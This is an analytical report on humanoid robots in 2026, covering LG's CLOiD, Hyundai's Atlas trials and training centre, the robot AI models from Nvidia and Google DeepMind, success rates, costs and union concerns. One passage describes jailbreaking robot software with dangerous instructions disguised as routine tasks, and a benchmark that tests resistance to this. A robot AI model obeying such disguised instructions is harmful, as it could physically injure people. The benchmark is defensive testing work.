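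CLOiD also connects to LG's ThinQ system, which lets it start a wash or turn on an oven without pressing any buttons. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Home Robot 'LG CLOiD' Demonstrates Housework at Pre-Booth Tour* described it fetching milk on 5 January, the day before the show opened, from a refrigerator whose door opened automatically as it approached. The automatic door was a deliberate choice. Jeon Hye-jeong, a researcher at LG's AI laboratory, later asked why the robot should do all the work when the appliances could help. This sensibly spares CLOiD the difficult job of pulling open a sealed door, but its performance in a room full of new LG appliances is weak evidence of how it would manage in a kitchen with a ten-year-old fridge.

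The Asia Business Daily gave the most favourable account of CLOiD. The robot folded a towel in half and then twice more, though less neatly than a person would. It put clothes into a washing machine without dropping any, picked up a key from beside a sofa, placed croissant dough in an oven and closed the door. It moved slowly but accurately. It also led visitors around the stand and stopped whenever someone came close, which is reassuring but could become a nuisance in a small family kitchen.

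heise's *LG household robot CLOiD to cook and wash in the future* also reported success with the washing machine, at a very slow pace. S&P Global timed a single towel at a little over 30 seconds. At that speed, a load of 20 towels would take more than ten minutes just to put in the machine.

Folding went worse in the demonstration that Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide described in *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026*. CLOiD left the first towel in a crumpled heap, and an LG employee straightened it and moved it closer. The second towel took a minute and came out crooked. CLOiD folded the third in half, then lowered its hands to its sides and stopped. Spoonauer guessed that it was confused or low on power. It may also have overheated, since Jeon said that repeatedly folding towels at CES had taught LG how important it was to manage heat.

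Three towels are too few to calculate a failure rate, and CLOiD had done better the day before. But reliability matters more than speed in a home robot. An owner who is out at work won't mind if the laundry takes three hours, but a robot that needs someone to come and help halfway through a towel saves them little effort.

### What has happened to CLOiD since?

LG did not tell visitors if or when it would sell CLOiD, according to TelecomTV's *Humanoid robots take centre stage at CES 2026*. However, 김 (2026), in *LG전자 클로이드, 집보다 공장 먼저 간다*, recalled that LG's chief executive, Ryu Jae-cheol, said at the show that the robot would leave the laboratory in about 2027. It left sooner than that and went to a factory.

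By mid-November 2026, LG was testing CLOiD at its washing-machine plant in Clarksville, Tennessee (Nam, 2026, *LG Electronics' Tennessee plant tops 10 mil. units in cumulative production*). More than 300 industrial robots already work there. CLOiD carries the top panels of washing machines and lines up and loads drain pumps (황, 2026, *LG전자 美 테네시 공장, 누적 생산 1000만대 돌파*). LG describes this as a trial of the technology, so it doesn't yet show that CLOiD can keep up with the production line. The tasks suit CLOiD better than housework because pumps and panels keep their shape, the floor is flat and there are no small children to avoid.

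The company has also built a training centre in Seoul with a mock home and a copy of part of the Tennessee line, where robots repeat tasks to produce data. LG first showed its robot publicly in a model living room, but 황 (2026), in *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보*, reports that the company plans to establish itself in manufacturing and logistics first and expand into home humanoids around 2030.

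Safety is one reason for the wait, because robots move around while appliances stay where you put them (전, 2026, *가전은 놓고 쓰지만 로봇은 돌아다닌다...LG전자, ‘안전 검증’ 나선다*). On 13 November LG signed an agreement with South Korea's robot industry institute to seek trial safety certification for CLOiD before selling it, and to help the institute develop its tests for humanoids.

LG is giving CLOiD legs. The Korea Daily's *LG humanoid robot CLOiD* (2026) includes the first picture of a two-legged version, taken from LG's invitation to its CES 2027 presentation on 5 January. LG has not disclosed what the new robot can do or when it might go on sale. Legs could let it climb the stairs that stop the wheeled model, but they would also make it more likely to fall on a child or a pet, a risk LG had chosen wheels to reduce.

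## What did Nvidia, Google, Hyundai and LG announce, and how does AI run a humanoid?

Most of the robotics deals at CES 2026 concerned software and computers. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, agreed to supply AI models for Atlas, and Hyundai offered its factories as a source of training data. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, released models and tools for other companies' robots, and LG was among the companies using Nvidia's technology. All four were counting on **robot foundation models**, which are large neural networks, trained on many tasks, that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

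### From an instruction to a moving joint

A conventional industrial robot can move a car part from a bin to a rack by replaying positions that an engineer has programmed. If someone pushes the bin ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses the part. A robot foundation model works out each movement from the latest camera images, so the part doesn't have to be in exactly the same place every time. Many of these models are **vision-language-action models**, which take in images and instructions and produce movement.

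Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute described a model of this kind for Atlas in August 2025. It was fairly small, with 450 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Going by their figures, moving a roof moulding from a bin to a rack would work roughly like this:

1. The model receives a short written instruction, such as "put the moulding in the top slot".
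2. It also receives images from the cameras in Atlas's head and the current positions of the joints.
3. It returns 48 sets of targets for the hands, feet, torso and neck. At 30 sets a second, they cover the next 1.6 seconds.
4. A separate controller turns each set into forces for the individual joints and keeps the robot balanced. Controllers like this typically run hundreds of times a second.
5. After 24 sets, or 0.8 seconds, the model receives new images and produces a new plan, which replaces the rest of the old one.

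A 20-second transfer would need 25 plans and 600 sets of targets. Frequent replanning lets the robot correct itself. If the moulding starts to slip, the next images show it at a different angle, and the next plan can include a better grip, as long as the training data contained something similar.

The model generates a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in several passes until they resemble the movements in its training data, much as an image generator turns random dots into a picture. This method, called diffusion, suits robots because most tasks have several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached around a post on the left and half on the right, a diffusion model can generate a movement around one side, while a model that averaged their movements would drive the arm into the post.

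Such a model has to run fast, which limits its size. Nvidia's 2025 technical paper on GR00T N1, its first model for humanoids, describes a network of 2.2 billion parameters in two parts. One interprets the images and the instruction ten times a second, and the other generates movements at 120 a second. The latest version, GR00T 2, came out in November 2026. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, its fast "Turbo" variant takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, so it can revise its plan about eight times a second.

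General-purpose AI models can now control robots too, but much more slowly. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on a robotics benchmark called RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds per response. GR00T 2 Turbo could make about 150 predictions in that time. GPT-6 Astra's speed is acceptable for deciding which part to fetch next, but it is too slow to catch a moulding that slips.

Companies therefore often put a slower reasoning model above the one that controls movement. Google DeepMind introduced such a pair in March 2025: Gemini Robotics for movement and Gemini Robotics-ER for "embodied reasoning", which means understanding objects, space and the steps of a job. When shown a coffee mug, for example, the reasoning model can work out a two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path towards it (Google DeepMind, 2025). In a later factory trial at Mercedes-Benz, the reasoning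 model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics controlled the robot's hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

A long job also requires memory. A robot filling a rack behind it needs a record of which slots it has filled, because the latest camera image may not show them. Many robot models work from only a short stretch of recent images. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes RoboTTT, an Nvidia research model that can use about a thousand times more image history than the leading alternatives.

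Traditionally, only the fast controller has handled balance, because a large network responds too slowly to steady a tripping robot. That division is becoming less strict. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, gave one model control of a humanoid's whole body. SiliconANGLE adds that the model can shift the robot's centre of gravity to reduce the risk of a fall. Whole-body control matters for a job like lifting a part off the floor, where the robot's reach, knee bend and foot position all depend on one another.

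### Where does the training data come from?

Chatbots learned from text that people had already put online. There is no comparable archive of robot movements, so companies have to make one. They draw on teleoperated demonstrations, simulation and video of people. 易 gives the amounts of recorded data that went into the first stage of training for GR00T 2:

| Source | Hours | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
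| Robots under teleoperation | 23,500 | Variety, because each hour needs a robot and an operator |
| People working with hand-held grippers | 10,000 | The movements of the robot's own arms and body |
| Video from cameras that people wore | 403,000 | Joint commands and the force of each grip |

**Teleoperation** produces the most useful data per hour, because the recording pairs each camera image with the exact movement the robot made. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Crowe that a robot "can learn almost anything you can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation". But some tasks are hard to demonstrate. An operator who can't feel how hard the robot is squeezing will struggle to demonstrate a delicate grip, and Parada said that tasks requiring sensors the robot lacks remain a limit.

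The 23,500 hours in the table would take 12 full-time operators about a year to record, not counting failed attempts and time spent resetting the scene. A large company can afford that, but a robot with a different arm or hand may need many new recordings.

A model that copies only good demonstrations also learns little about recovering from mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make them. A small error can put the robot in a position the demonstrations never covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. This is why the corrections Boston Dynamics engineers made at the CES booth were valuable as training data.

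**Simulation** avoids the cost of robots and operators, because thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. Unitree used it to teach its robots balance. Agility Robotics used it to train the software that controls Digit's whole body, according to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), and has since put the robot to work at the logistics company GXO and at Schaeffler.

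A simulator only approximates the real world. Simulation still works fairly well for walking, because the robot touches the ground mainly through the soles of its feet. Plugging in a cable is much harder to simulate because the cable bends, several fingers press on it at once, and an error of a millimetre can keep the plug from going in. Docca says researchers are now using simulation for such work, including aligning gears and assembling small components. Another Nvidia project, GRAIL, generates virtual objects and scenes automatically, so people don't have to build every bin, shelf and part before a simulated robot can practise with it.

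**Video of people** is by far the most plentiful source, and it made up 92 percent of the recorded hours for GR00T 2. A person wearing a head camera can record cooking, repairs and packing in many places. But the video doesn't measure how far each joint turned or how hard the hand pressed, and a human hand is shaped differently from a robot's.

Nvidia's GR00T 2 is a "world action model", which predicts the robot's next actions and the next camera images together. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. A video of a person doing the same task can help train the model to make the second prediction, even though the video contains no robot commands.

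There is some evidence that training on human video works. As Nvidia trained the model on more of this video, which can be collected without a robot, its average progress on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50 to 70 percent. Progress is a more generous measure than success, since a robot can earn credit for picking up a part even if it then drops it.

Human demonstrations can also replace robot demonstrations of a particular task. In one experiment, a robot learned from video of people putting filter paper into a laboratory funnel and wetting it. It then completed the task in 65 percent of attempts, although nobody had teleoperated it through that task. A different robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60 percent of attempts after training on demonstrations with hand-held grippers. Both robots first needed general movement data from their own bodies, so human demonstrations reduce the need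 for teleoperation but don't eliminate it.

### How well do the models handle new tasks?

TelecomTV reported during CES that the analyst firm CCS Insight thought humanoids were still far from commercial reality and would need "significant progress in general-purpose AI models". Much of that progress would have to be in handling tasks and objects that are new to the robot. If a factory must collect thousands of demonstrations for every new part, a humanoid has little advantage over an ordinary programmed robot arm.

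Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. It succeeded 40 percent of the time with no demonstrations and 95 percent of the time after five demonstrations of each task, which amounted to less than three minutes of data, according to 易. The second figure is more useful for a factory, because an engineer can easily spend three minutes demonstrating a task, while a robot that fails 60 percent of the time is unusable.

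These results make Boston Dynamics' claim that customers can teach Atlas a new application in less than a day look more plausible, at least for reaching a 95 percent success rate. Eliminating the remaining five percent of failures could take much longer. Nvidia got somewhat closer to 100 percent by combining GR00T 2 with a reasoning model that planned each job and checked the result. Robots tried to assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each, and succeeded 97 or 98 times with every kind.

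Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2 give a better idea of what humanoids find difficult. The company tested it on Apollo, the humanoid from Apptronik, with two different makes of hand. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates:

| Task | Hands | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | Inspire | 76.3% |
| Pick up from a table | Inspire | 68.4% |
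| Pick up from the floor | Inspire | 45.7% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | SharpaWave | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | SharpaWave | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | SharpaWave | 44% |
| Close or open a ziplock bag | SharpaWave | 40% |
| Use a dustpan | SharpaWave | 32% |

Screwing in a light bulb is harder for a robot than unscrewing one, though the two tasks look almost identical to a person. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, so the robot only has to turn it. To screw one in, the robot must first find the thread, partly by feel, and keep the bulb straight. Reaching the floor is probably harder than reaching the shelf because the robot has to bend a long way and keep its balance.

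The Franka Duo, a pair of ordinary robot arms with simple grippers, scored 74.2 percent on general picking and placing, about the same as Apollo's result with the shelf, though the tests may not have been equally difficult. Both figures are far below what a production line needs. A home robot would face tasks like the bags and the dustpan every day.

The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it as more dexterous, more reliable and safer. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, reports that Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, with success rates from 30 to 100 percent, and that it worked 20 to 30 percent faster than its predecessor. In the trial at Mercedes-Benz, it picked and packed car parts with a 96 percent success rate.

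A 96 percent success rate is impressive for a robot learning from data, but it still means one failure in every 25 parts. If failures were independent, the robot would have only a 44 percent chance of handling 20 parts in a row. A robot that notices a dropped part and picks it up loses a few seconds, but one that carries on may send an incomplete set of parts to the assembly line. Checking its own work is therefore as important as dexterity, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes better understanding of video as one of the main advances in Google's reasoning model.

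### Jensen Huang's case for physical AI

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a keynote at CES the day Atlas appeared. "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here," he said in Nvidia's announcement. He argued that AI had so far worked mainly with information, while a large part of the economy consists of making and moving things. **Physical AI**, the industry's name for AI that perceives and acts through machines, would extend AI to that work. TelecomTV reports that he put the manufacturing and logistics industries at $50 trillion.

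The $50 trillion figure measures the size of the industries that might use robots, and it is generous even for that. The World Bank puts the value that manufacturers add worldwide at roughly $17 trillion a year, so the figure probably represents total sales, which count the same material several times. The steel in a car door, for example, is counted when the steelmaker sells it, when a parts maker sells the door, and when the carmaker sells the car.

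Robot sales would be a tiny fraction of Huang's $50 trillion even if humanoids did very well. If Hyundai's planned factory made 30,000 Atlas robots a year and sold each for $150,000, the lower of TechRadar's two guesses, its annual revenue would be $4.5 billion, less than a hundredth of one percent of that figure. Huang's number explains why investors find the field attractive, but it isn't a forecast of how many tasks robots will be able to do or when.

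### What does Nvidia sell to robot makers?

Nvidia doesn't sell a humanoid of its own. It supplies almost everything else that a company needs to develop one:

- **Models.** At CES it released a new version of GR00T for humanoids and updated Cosmos, a family of models that generate and interpret video of the physical world. GR00T 2 replaced the former in November.
- **Simulation tools.** Isaac Sim provides virtual surroundings, and Isaac Lab trains robots in them. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) covers the latest version, which came out alongside GR00T 2.
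- **Robot computers.** The Jetson Thor series runs AI models inside the robot. At CES Nvidia added a cheaper module, the T4000, at $1,999 each for orders of 1,000.
- **A reference humanoid.** In October 2026 Nvidia published a humanoid design for other developers to build on, together with more datasets. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, says the aim was to draw more industrial robot makers into a single set of software.

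Boston Dynamics, LG, Neura Robotics and the construction-machinery maker Caterpillar were using Nvidia's technology by January. In November The Robot Report also listed Siemens, Bosch Research, two American universities and several robot-software start-ups as users. The list shows how widely developers use Nvidia's tools but not how well their robots work, since a laboratory trying out Isaac Lab counts as a user just as a company with robots in a factory does.

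Nvidia gives away much of this software. By mid-November it had published 100,000 hours of the human video used to train GR00T 2, and it planned to release the model in December. It makes its money from hardware. A developer needs data-centre chips to train a model, more chips to run simulations, and a computer inside each finished robot.

The computer inside the robot is probably the smallest of these businesses for now. If all 30,000 robots from Hyundai's planned factory carried a $1,999 module, Nvidia would take in about $60 million a year. In October 2025, Nvidia and Hyundai announced plans for an AI data centre with 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those chips would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion at the $30,000 to $40,000 each that Huang once quoted, although Hyundai also wants them for cars and factory software. Nvidia can therefore profit from humanoids long before anybody knows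 which ones are useful, even if most are not.

Free models also put pressure on start-ups that hoped to sell their own robot "brain". 易 sees them caught between Nvidia and the makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 64.9 percent on a set of two-armed tasks. In that account, the start-ups can still offer engineering for precise work, touch and fast reactions. Some are also Nvidia's partners. The Robot Report says Nvidia plans to invest in the South Korean company RLWRLD, which already uses its tools.

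Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, three days after GR00T 2 launched. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Nvidia's board said it expected product plans to continue without interruption. The robotics business had relied heavily on Huang to sell its products, but developers who have built their software around Isaac and Jetson have practical reasons to stay.

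**Qualcomm**, best known for mobile phone chips, challenged Nvidia in robot computers at CES with the Dragonwing IQ10 series, part of a larger package of hardware and software. The chips are meant for humanoids and for warehouse robots that navigate on their own. Qualcomm's experience with low-power phone chips could be an advantage, because a robot's computer and legs share a battery. Nvidia's top Jetson Thor module can use up to 130 watts, which would add up to about half a kilowatt-hour over one of Atlas's four-hour shifts. But a robot maker that switched to Qualcomm would have to move software it had developed with Nvidia's tools, and lower power use alone might not justify the work.

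### Why did Boston Dynamics choose Google DeepMind?

Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with Google DeepMind on 5 January, as part of Hyundai's presentation. Google DeepMind would adapt its Gemini Robotics models for Atlas and receive a fleet of the robots. Boston Dynamics said the aim was to give Atlas "greater cognitive capabilities". Its announcement includes no price, duration or exclusivity terms.

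Boston Dynamics has spent three decades on balance and movement, but with revenue of around $130 million a year, it could hardly afford to train a frontier AI model. Google DeepMind has such models but no humanoid of its own to test them on. DeepMind also had some experience of working with Boston Dynamics, its former sister company. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* had already named Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the "trusted testers" of the reasoning model.

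Hyundai will contribute data from its factories, which will go to RMAC, its training centre in Georgia. Wong Jae Lee, a vice president in Hyundai's manufacturing division, told the CES audience that no company has more real-world data. That may be true of records from machines and assembly lines, but most people in a car plant don't wear cameras or sensors, and Hyundai would still have to turn their work into data a robot can learn from. Parada said that collecting real-world data is expensive and that Google DeepMind was looking for ways to let Atlas handle objects it had not seen before.

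Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, had already stepped down in November 2025 after nearly two decades at the company and joined its partner, Google DeepMind, as vice president of hardware engineering. Demis Hassabis, its head, presented the appointment as part of the robotics team's rapid growth. Saunders should make cooperation on Atlas easier, since he knows the robot well. His job title also suggests that Google DeepMind wants more say over hardware than a software supplier would need.

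It was unclear in January what the deal would mean for the other two organisations working on AI for Atlas, the Toyota Research Institute and the Hyundai-funded Robotics and AI Institute, but Crowe expected changes. Google's models would not necessarily displace Nvidia, because a robot can run one company's model on another company's computer, and Boston Dynamics had announced in 2025 that it was building Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer into Atlas.

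Gemini Robotics has improved considerably since the deal. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes new features that control a robot "from feet to fingertips" and let robots work as a team. A smaller version runs on a humanoid's own computer, and Google DeepMind says it can adapt to a new robot with a few hours of training, according to SiliconANGLE. Onboard computing could be useful in a car plant, where a robot shouldn't stop mid-lift because the network has failed.

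Apptronik also benefits from Gemini. Its latest humanoid, Apollo 2, achieved the 96 percent result at Mercedes-Benz by picking parts into kits, which is close to the parts sequencing that Atlas is learning for Hyundai. Gemini therefore gives Atlas no advantage over Apollo unless Boston Dynamics can get more out of the model with better hardware or training data.

Robots that obey ordinary language also create a new safety problem. Jailbreaking, which means tricking an AI into ignoring its rules, may make a chatbot produce harmful text, but it might make a robot act on a harmful request. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test of whether robot software refuses dangerous instructions disguised as routine tasks. The company reports 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, its main AI model, and 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. EconoTimes notes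 that Google DeepMind did not identify the higher figure as a score on the new test. The test does not cover the more ordinary danger of a robot misjudging where a person is standing.

### LG as a robot maker and a supplier

LG's agreements attracted less attention than CLOiD, its household robot. TelecomTV lists LG among the companies that use Nvidia's technology to develop robots, so LG shares a supplier with Boston Dynamics. The arrangement lets LG concentrate on household tasks and appliances while Nvidia develops the simulation tools and computers that robot makers need.

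LG also wants to sell parts to other robot makers. At CES it introduced Axium, a brand of actuators for service robots. This is a sensible extension of its business, since it already makes motors in large numbers for washing machines and air conditioners. Actuators probably make up most of a humanoid's material cost, so LG could do well by supplying other companies even if few households buy its own robot, CLOiD. Hyundai Mobis has the same opportunity.

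By late 2026, LG's clearest progress was in collecting data. Its training centre in Seoul aims to have 500,000 hours of data in 2027, more than 20 times the teleoperated data behind GR00T 2. How much that helps will depend on how varied the data is, because a thousand hours of folding the same towel in the same mock bedroom would teach a robot less than a hundred hours spread across a hundred homes.

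### Nvidia and Hyundai's wider alliance

In June 2026 Huang travelled to Seoul to meet Chung Euisun, Hyundai's executive chair. Hyundai had turned its headquarters lobby into a testing ground for physical AI, where robots watered the plants, made deliveries and handled security. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* that the two companies then set out a broader plan for robotics, manufacturing and vehicles, centred on Atlas and a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in South Korea.

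Huang told reporters that the companies were "very very close" to industrialising robotics. The claim is too vague to check, because industrialising could mean making robots in a factory, which several companies already do, or having them do useful work in one at an acceptable cost.

Hyundai appeals to Nvidia as a customer because it needs chips to train models, simulate factories and run both cars and robots. Hyundai gets early access to Nvidia's tools and a partner with more AI experience than any carmaker. It also avoids relying on one supplier for Atlas, since Google DeepMind provides models and Nvidia provides computers and competing models. The drawback is that the companies have to coordinate. When a robot drops a part, the fault might lie in Google's model, Nvidia's computer, a Mobis actuator or Boston Dynamics' controller, and engineers from several companies may have to work out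 which.

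## How close is Atlas to working in Hyundai's factories?

In early December 2026, Atlas was still in training. Hyundai plans to give the robot its first production job in 2028, sorting parts at the Metaplant, the company's electric and hybrid car plant near Savannah, Georgia. Atlas already practises that job elsewhere on the site. Neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics has published figures on how quickly or reliably it works there, so outsiders must judge its progress from trials, spending and target dates.

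### The trial that *60 Minutes* filmed

In October 2025 Boston Dynamics took Atlas to the Metaplant and invited the American television programme *60 Minutes* to watch. CBS broadcast the report on 4 January 2026, the night before Hyundai's CES presentation. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) described the robot as already working, but CBS News' headline, *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, was more accurate.

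Atlas practised sorting roof racks for the assembly line. The heise article *Atlas sorts car parts* reported that the robot worked largely without human help, which doesn't show how often somebody had to step in.

The Metaplant was already highly automated. MotorBiscuit counted more than 1,000 robots and 1,500 people there. Parts sequencing is harder to automate than welding because the parts keep changing. A plant may build a car with black roof rails, then one with silver rails and then one with none, and somebody has to put the right part in the right slot for each car.

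On a hypothetical line that finishes one car a minute, with a left and a right roof-rack rail for each car, Atlas would have 30 seconds per rail. If it got one rail in a hundred wrong, it would make about ten mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and each could hold up the line unless someone noticed it in time. A television report can show that Atlas can sort roof racks, but a plant manager would want to know how many mistakes it makes over several weeks.

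Hyundai kept the robot away from production. BGR's *Robots Are Taking Over The Human Labor Industry, Starting With This Hyundai Facility* described a separate training area and expected Atlas to need at least several years of practice before doing these tasks on the real line. But in its product announcement, Boston Dynamics called Hyundai its first customer, "with a completed deployment last year". Robot makers often count a supervised trial as a deployment, though most readers will assume that a deployed robot is doing regular work.

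### What do robots and trainers do at RMAC?

Hyundai built the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) so that Atlas could practise in realistic surroundings without stopping a production line. The centre began pilot operations in June 2026 and opened fully on 22 September, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. At the centre, Atlas is learning to prepare materials for delivery within the plant and to sort parts into assembly order.

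Trainers first guide Atlas through a task by teleoperation, according to ifeng's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Atlas then repeats the task many times while researchers watch. Hyundai wants to verify the robot's performance before moving it to the production line.

A promotional documentary that Boston Dynamics released on 30 September shows some of this practice. The Korea Daily describes a hall with car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches, arranged much as in a plant. Atlas bends at the waist and lifts a wheel and tyre with both arms. It also carries parts between workbenches and moves around a car alongside another Atlas.

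The wheel is a better test of strength than the roof mouldings Atlas handled at CES, because a car wheel with its tyre often weighs 20 to 25 kg, close to the robot's 30 kg limit for sustained work. Sharing the space with another Atlas is also useful practice, because each robot has to allow for a moving obstacle. But researchers stood beside the robots and checked their monitors throughout, and the film's producers could choose which attempts to show.

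Neither Lee nor The Korea Daily gives the number of robots at RMAC, their speed or their error rate, and Boston Dynamics has not published how many it has built. The most specific figure is from Boston Dynamics, which told the documentary makers that it had cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80 percent in turning the prototype into a product. The effect on the whole robot depends on how much of its cost those components make up. If they made up half the material cost and became 70 percent cheaper, the total material cost would fall by 35 percent.

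Hyundai plans to move RMAC into a new building on the same site in 2027, with about ten times the space. Enlarging the centre before any Atlas has started production work suggests that Hyundai expects training to be a bottleneck. More space would let more robots practise at once, on a wider range of jobs. Boston Dynamics also wants to explore uses outside the car industry from 2027.

In June, Boston Dynamics (2026) also announced a $100 million project to turn a 323,000-square-foot building near its Massachusetts headquarters into a centre for manufacturing, research, AI and workforce training. It expects the project to create 1,250 jobs by 2033. In October it appointed a new chief executive, Rohit Prasad, who had been Amazon's head scientist for AI and its voice assistant, Alexa. His background suits Atlas, whose hardware is ahead of its software. Pearl (2026) notes in *Amid Its Big Humanoid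 Robot Rollout* that he takes over as the company tries to move from viral videos to large-scale manufacturing.

### The plan for 25,000 robots

Hyundai wants to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants around the world "over the next few years", in Lee's words. It announced the figure in May 2026. The main dates are:

| Year | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2027 | RMAC moves to its larger building |
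| 2028 | Atlas starts parts sequencing at the Metaplant, and Hyundai's robot factory reaches a capacity of 30,000 a year |
| 2029 | Atlas may start at Kia's plant in Georgia |
| 2030 | Atlas moves on to assembling parts |

The targets for parts sequencing and assembly were the same in September as in the January roadmap that Axios described. That is mildly encouraging, but the first important deadline was still more than a year away. Hyundai plans to introduce the robots gradually, so it might meet the 2028 target with only a small group of robots at one plant.

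Moving from sequencing to assembly will be a large step. To sequence a part, Atlas has to pick it up and put it in a slot with some room to spare. To assemble it, Atlas may have to line up a bolt with a hole and tighten the bolt with the right force. In Google DeepMind's tests, a humanoid was likewise far better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in. Mistakes in assembly are also more serious. A worker on the line will probably notice a roof rail of the wrong colour, but a loose bolt may leave the factory inside the car.

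The planned factory looks too large for Hyundai's own needs. If it made only Atlas robots at full capacity, it could produce all 25,000 in ten months. After that, Hyundai would have to find outside buyers for most of its output, use part of the factory for Spot and Stretch, or run it well below capacity. The factory is still a plan. The Korea Daily wrote on 1 October that Hyundai had already built it, but nine days earlier Lee had quoted a Hyundai official as saying the group was "planning" it.

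### Hyundai buys SoftBank's last stake

Hyundai moved to take full control of Boston Dynamics while preparing these plans. It held 88 percent of the company in January 2026, according to The Decoder. In mid-July it confirmed it would buy SoftBank's remaining share of roughly 10 percent.

Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* put the price at about $335 million, citing Reuters and South Korean media. It also gave the amount as 500 million won, which is only about $350,000, so the correct figure must be 500 billion. If a tenth of the company cost $335 million, the whole company was worth around $3.4 billion, three times the valuation in Hyundai's 2021 purchase.

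Hyundai said full ownership of Boston Dynamics would give it more freedom over long-term investment, strategy and a possible stock market listing. Long-term investment matters to Boston Dynamics because its earlier owners, Google and SoftBank, both gave up control before Atlas became a product. A listing could make the company easier to judge, because it would have to publish its accounts.

### Can a $130,000 robot pay for itself in two years?

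Carscoops reports that each Atlas costs $130,000 and that Hyundai expects to earn this back within two years, so each robot would have to save $65,000 a year. How hard that is depends on how many hours the robot works and how fast it is compared with a person.

A robot that works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year is busy for 4,000 hours. At human pace, it replaces 4,000 hours of human work and must save $16.25 for each of them. At half that pace, it replaces only 2,000 hours and must save $32.50 for each. The same calculation for other working patterns gives:

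| Robot's working hours a year | Saving needed per human hour replaced, at human pace | At half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $32.50 | $65.00 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $16.25 | $32.50 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | $10.83 | $21.67 |

Running Atlas for a second shift halves the amount it must save per hour to cover its cost, even if it works no faster. This is why Hyundai cares so much about battery swaps and continuous operation.

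The table leaves out maintenance and supervision, and supervision could easily decide whether Atlas pays for itself. Suppose an hour of human work costs the plant $40, including benefits. Over two shifts, an Atlas that needed no supervision could pay for itself at 41 percent of human pace. If one technician, also costing $40 an hour, supervised four robots, each robot's share would be $40,000 a year, and Atlas would have to reach 66 percent of human pace. If every robot needed its own technician, Atlas would have to work 41 percent faster than a person.

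The researchers who stand beside the robots at RMAC are developing the technology, so their presence is a poor guide to staffing in a finished plant. But Atlas cannot meet Hyundai's target until it can work without most of them. A slow robot that works alone for a whole shift could be worth more than a fast one that needs help every ten minutes.

The two-year target is also demanding. If a robot worked 4,000 hours a year for five years, its purchase price would work out to $6.50 an hour, before maintenance and supervision. Atlas could therefore miss the target and still be a reasonable investment if its joints and hands lasted long enough. Nobody outside the company can check whether they will yet, because the product version is less than a year old.

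### Why did Hyundai's workers strike?

After Atlas launched in January, Hyundai's South Korean union responded that the robot would never take on a role without the workers' agreement. In June, Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union was preparing to use a possible strike to win job protection.

One of its demands was for production workers to receive a fixed salary instead of hourly pay, because automation can cut a worker's income without eliminating the job. If a robot takes over a fifth of someone's hours, an hourly worker may lose a fifth of their basic pay, while a salaried worker loses nothing. Meeting the demand would weaken Hyundai's case for buying Atlas, since the company would keep paying for the hours the robot had replaced until it could move the worker to another job or the worker retired.

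Management argued that Hyundai needed new technology to stay competitive and that robots would create other work. Jang Jae-hoon, a Hyundai vice chair, said people would still have to operate, train and maintain the robot fleets, according to ifeng. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, had made a similar point in January and added that it could be years before robots replaced workers.

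The robots will create some work. RMAC already employs trainers, and someone will have to replace broken limbs. But the robots have to replace more work than they create if Hyundai is to recoup their cost through lower labour costs. If each robot worked at human pace and one technician looked after four of them, the plant would need one person where it had needed four. Hyundai could avoid layoffs by letting retirements shrink the workforce or by building more cars, but someone who has spent twenty years fitting doors won't necessarily get the technician's job.

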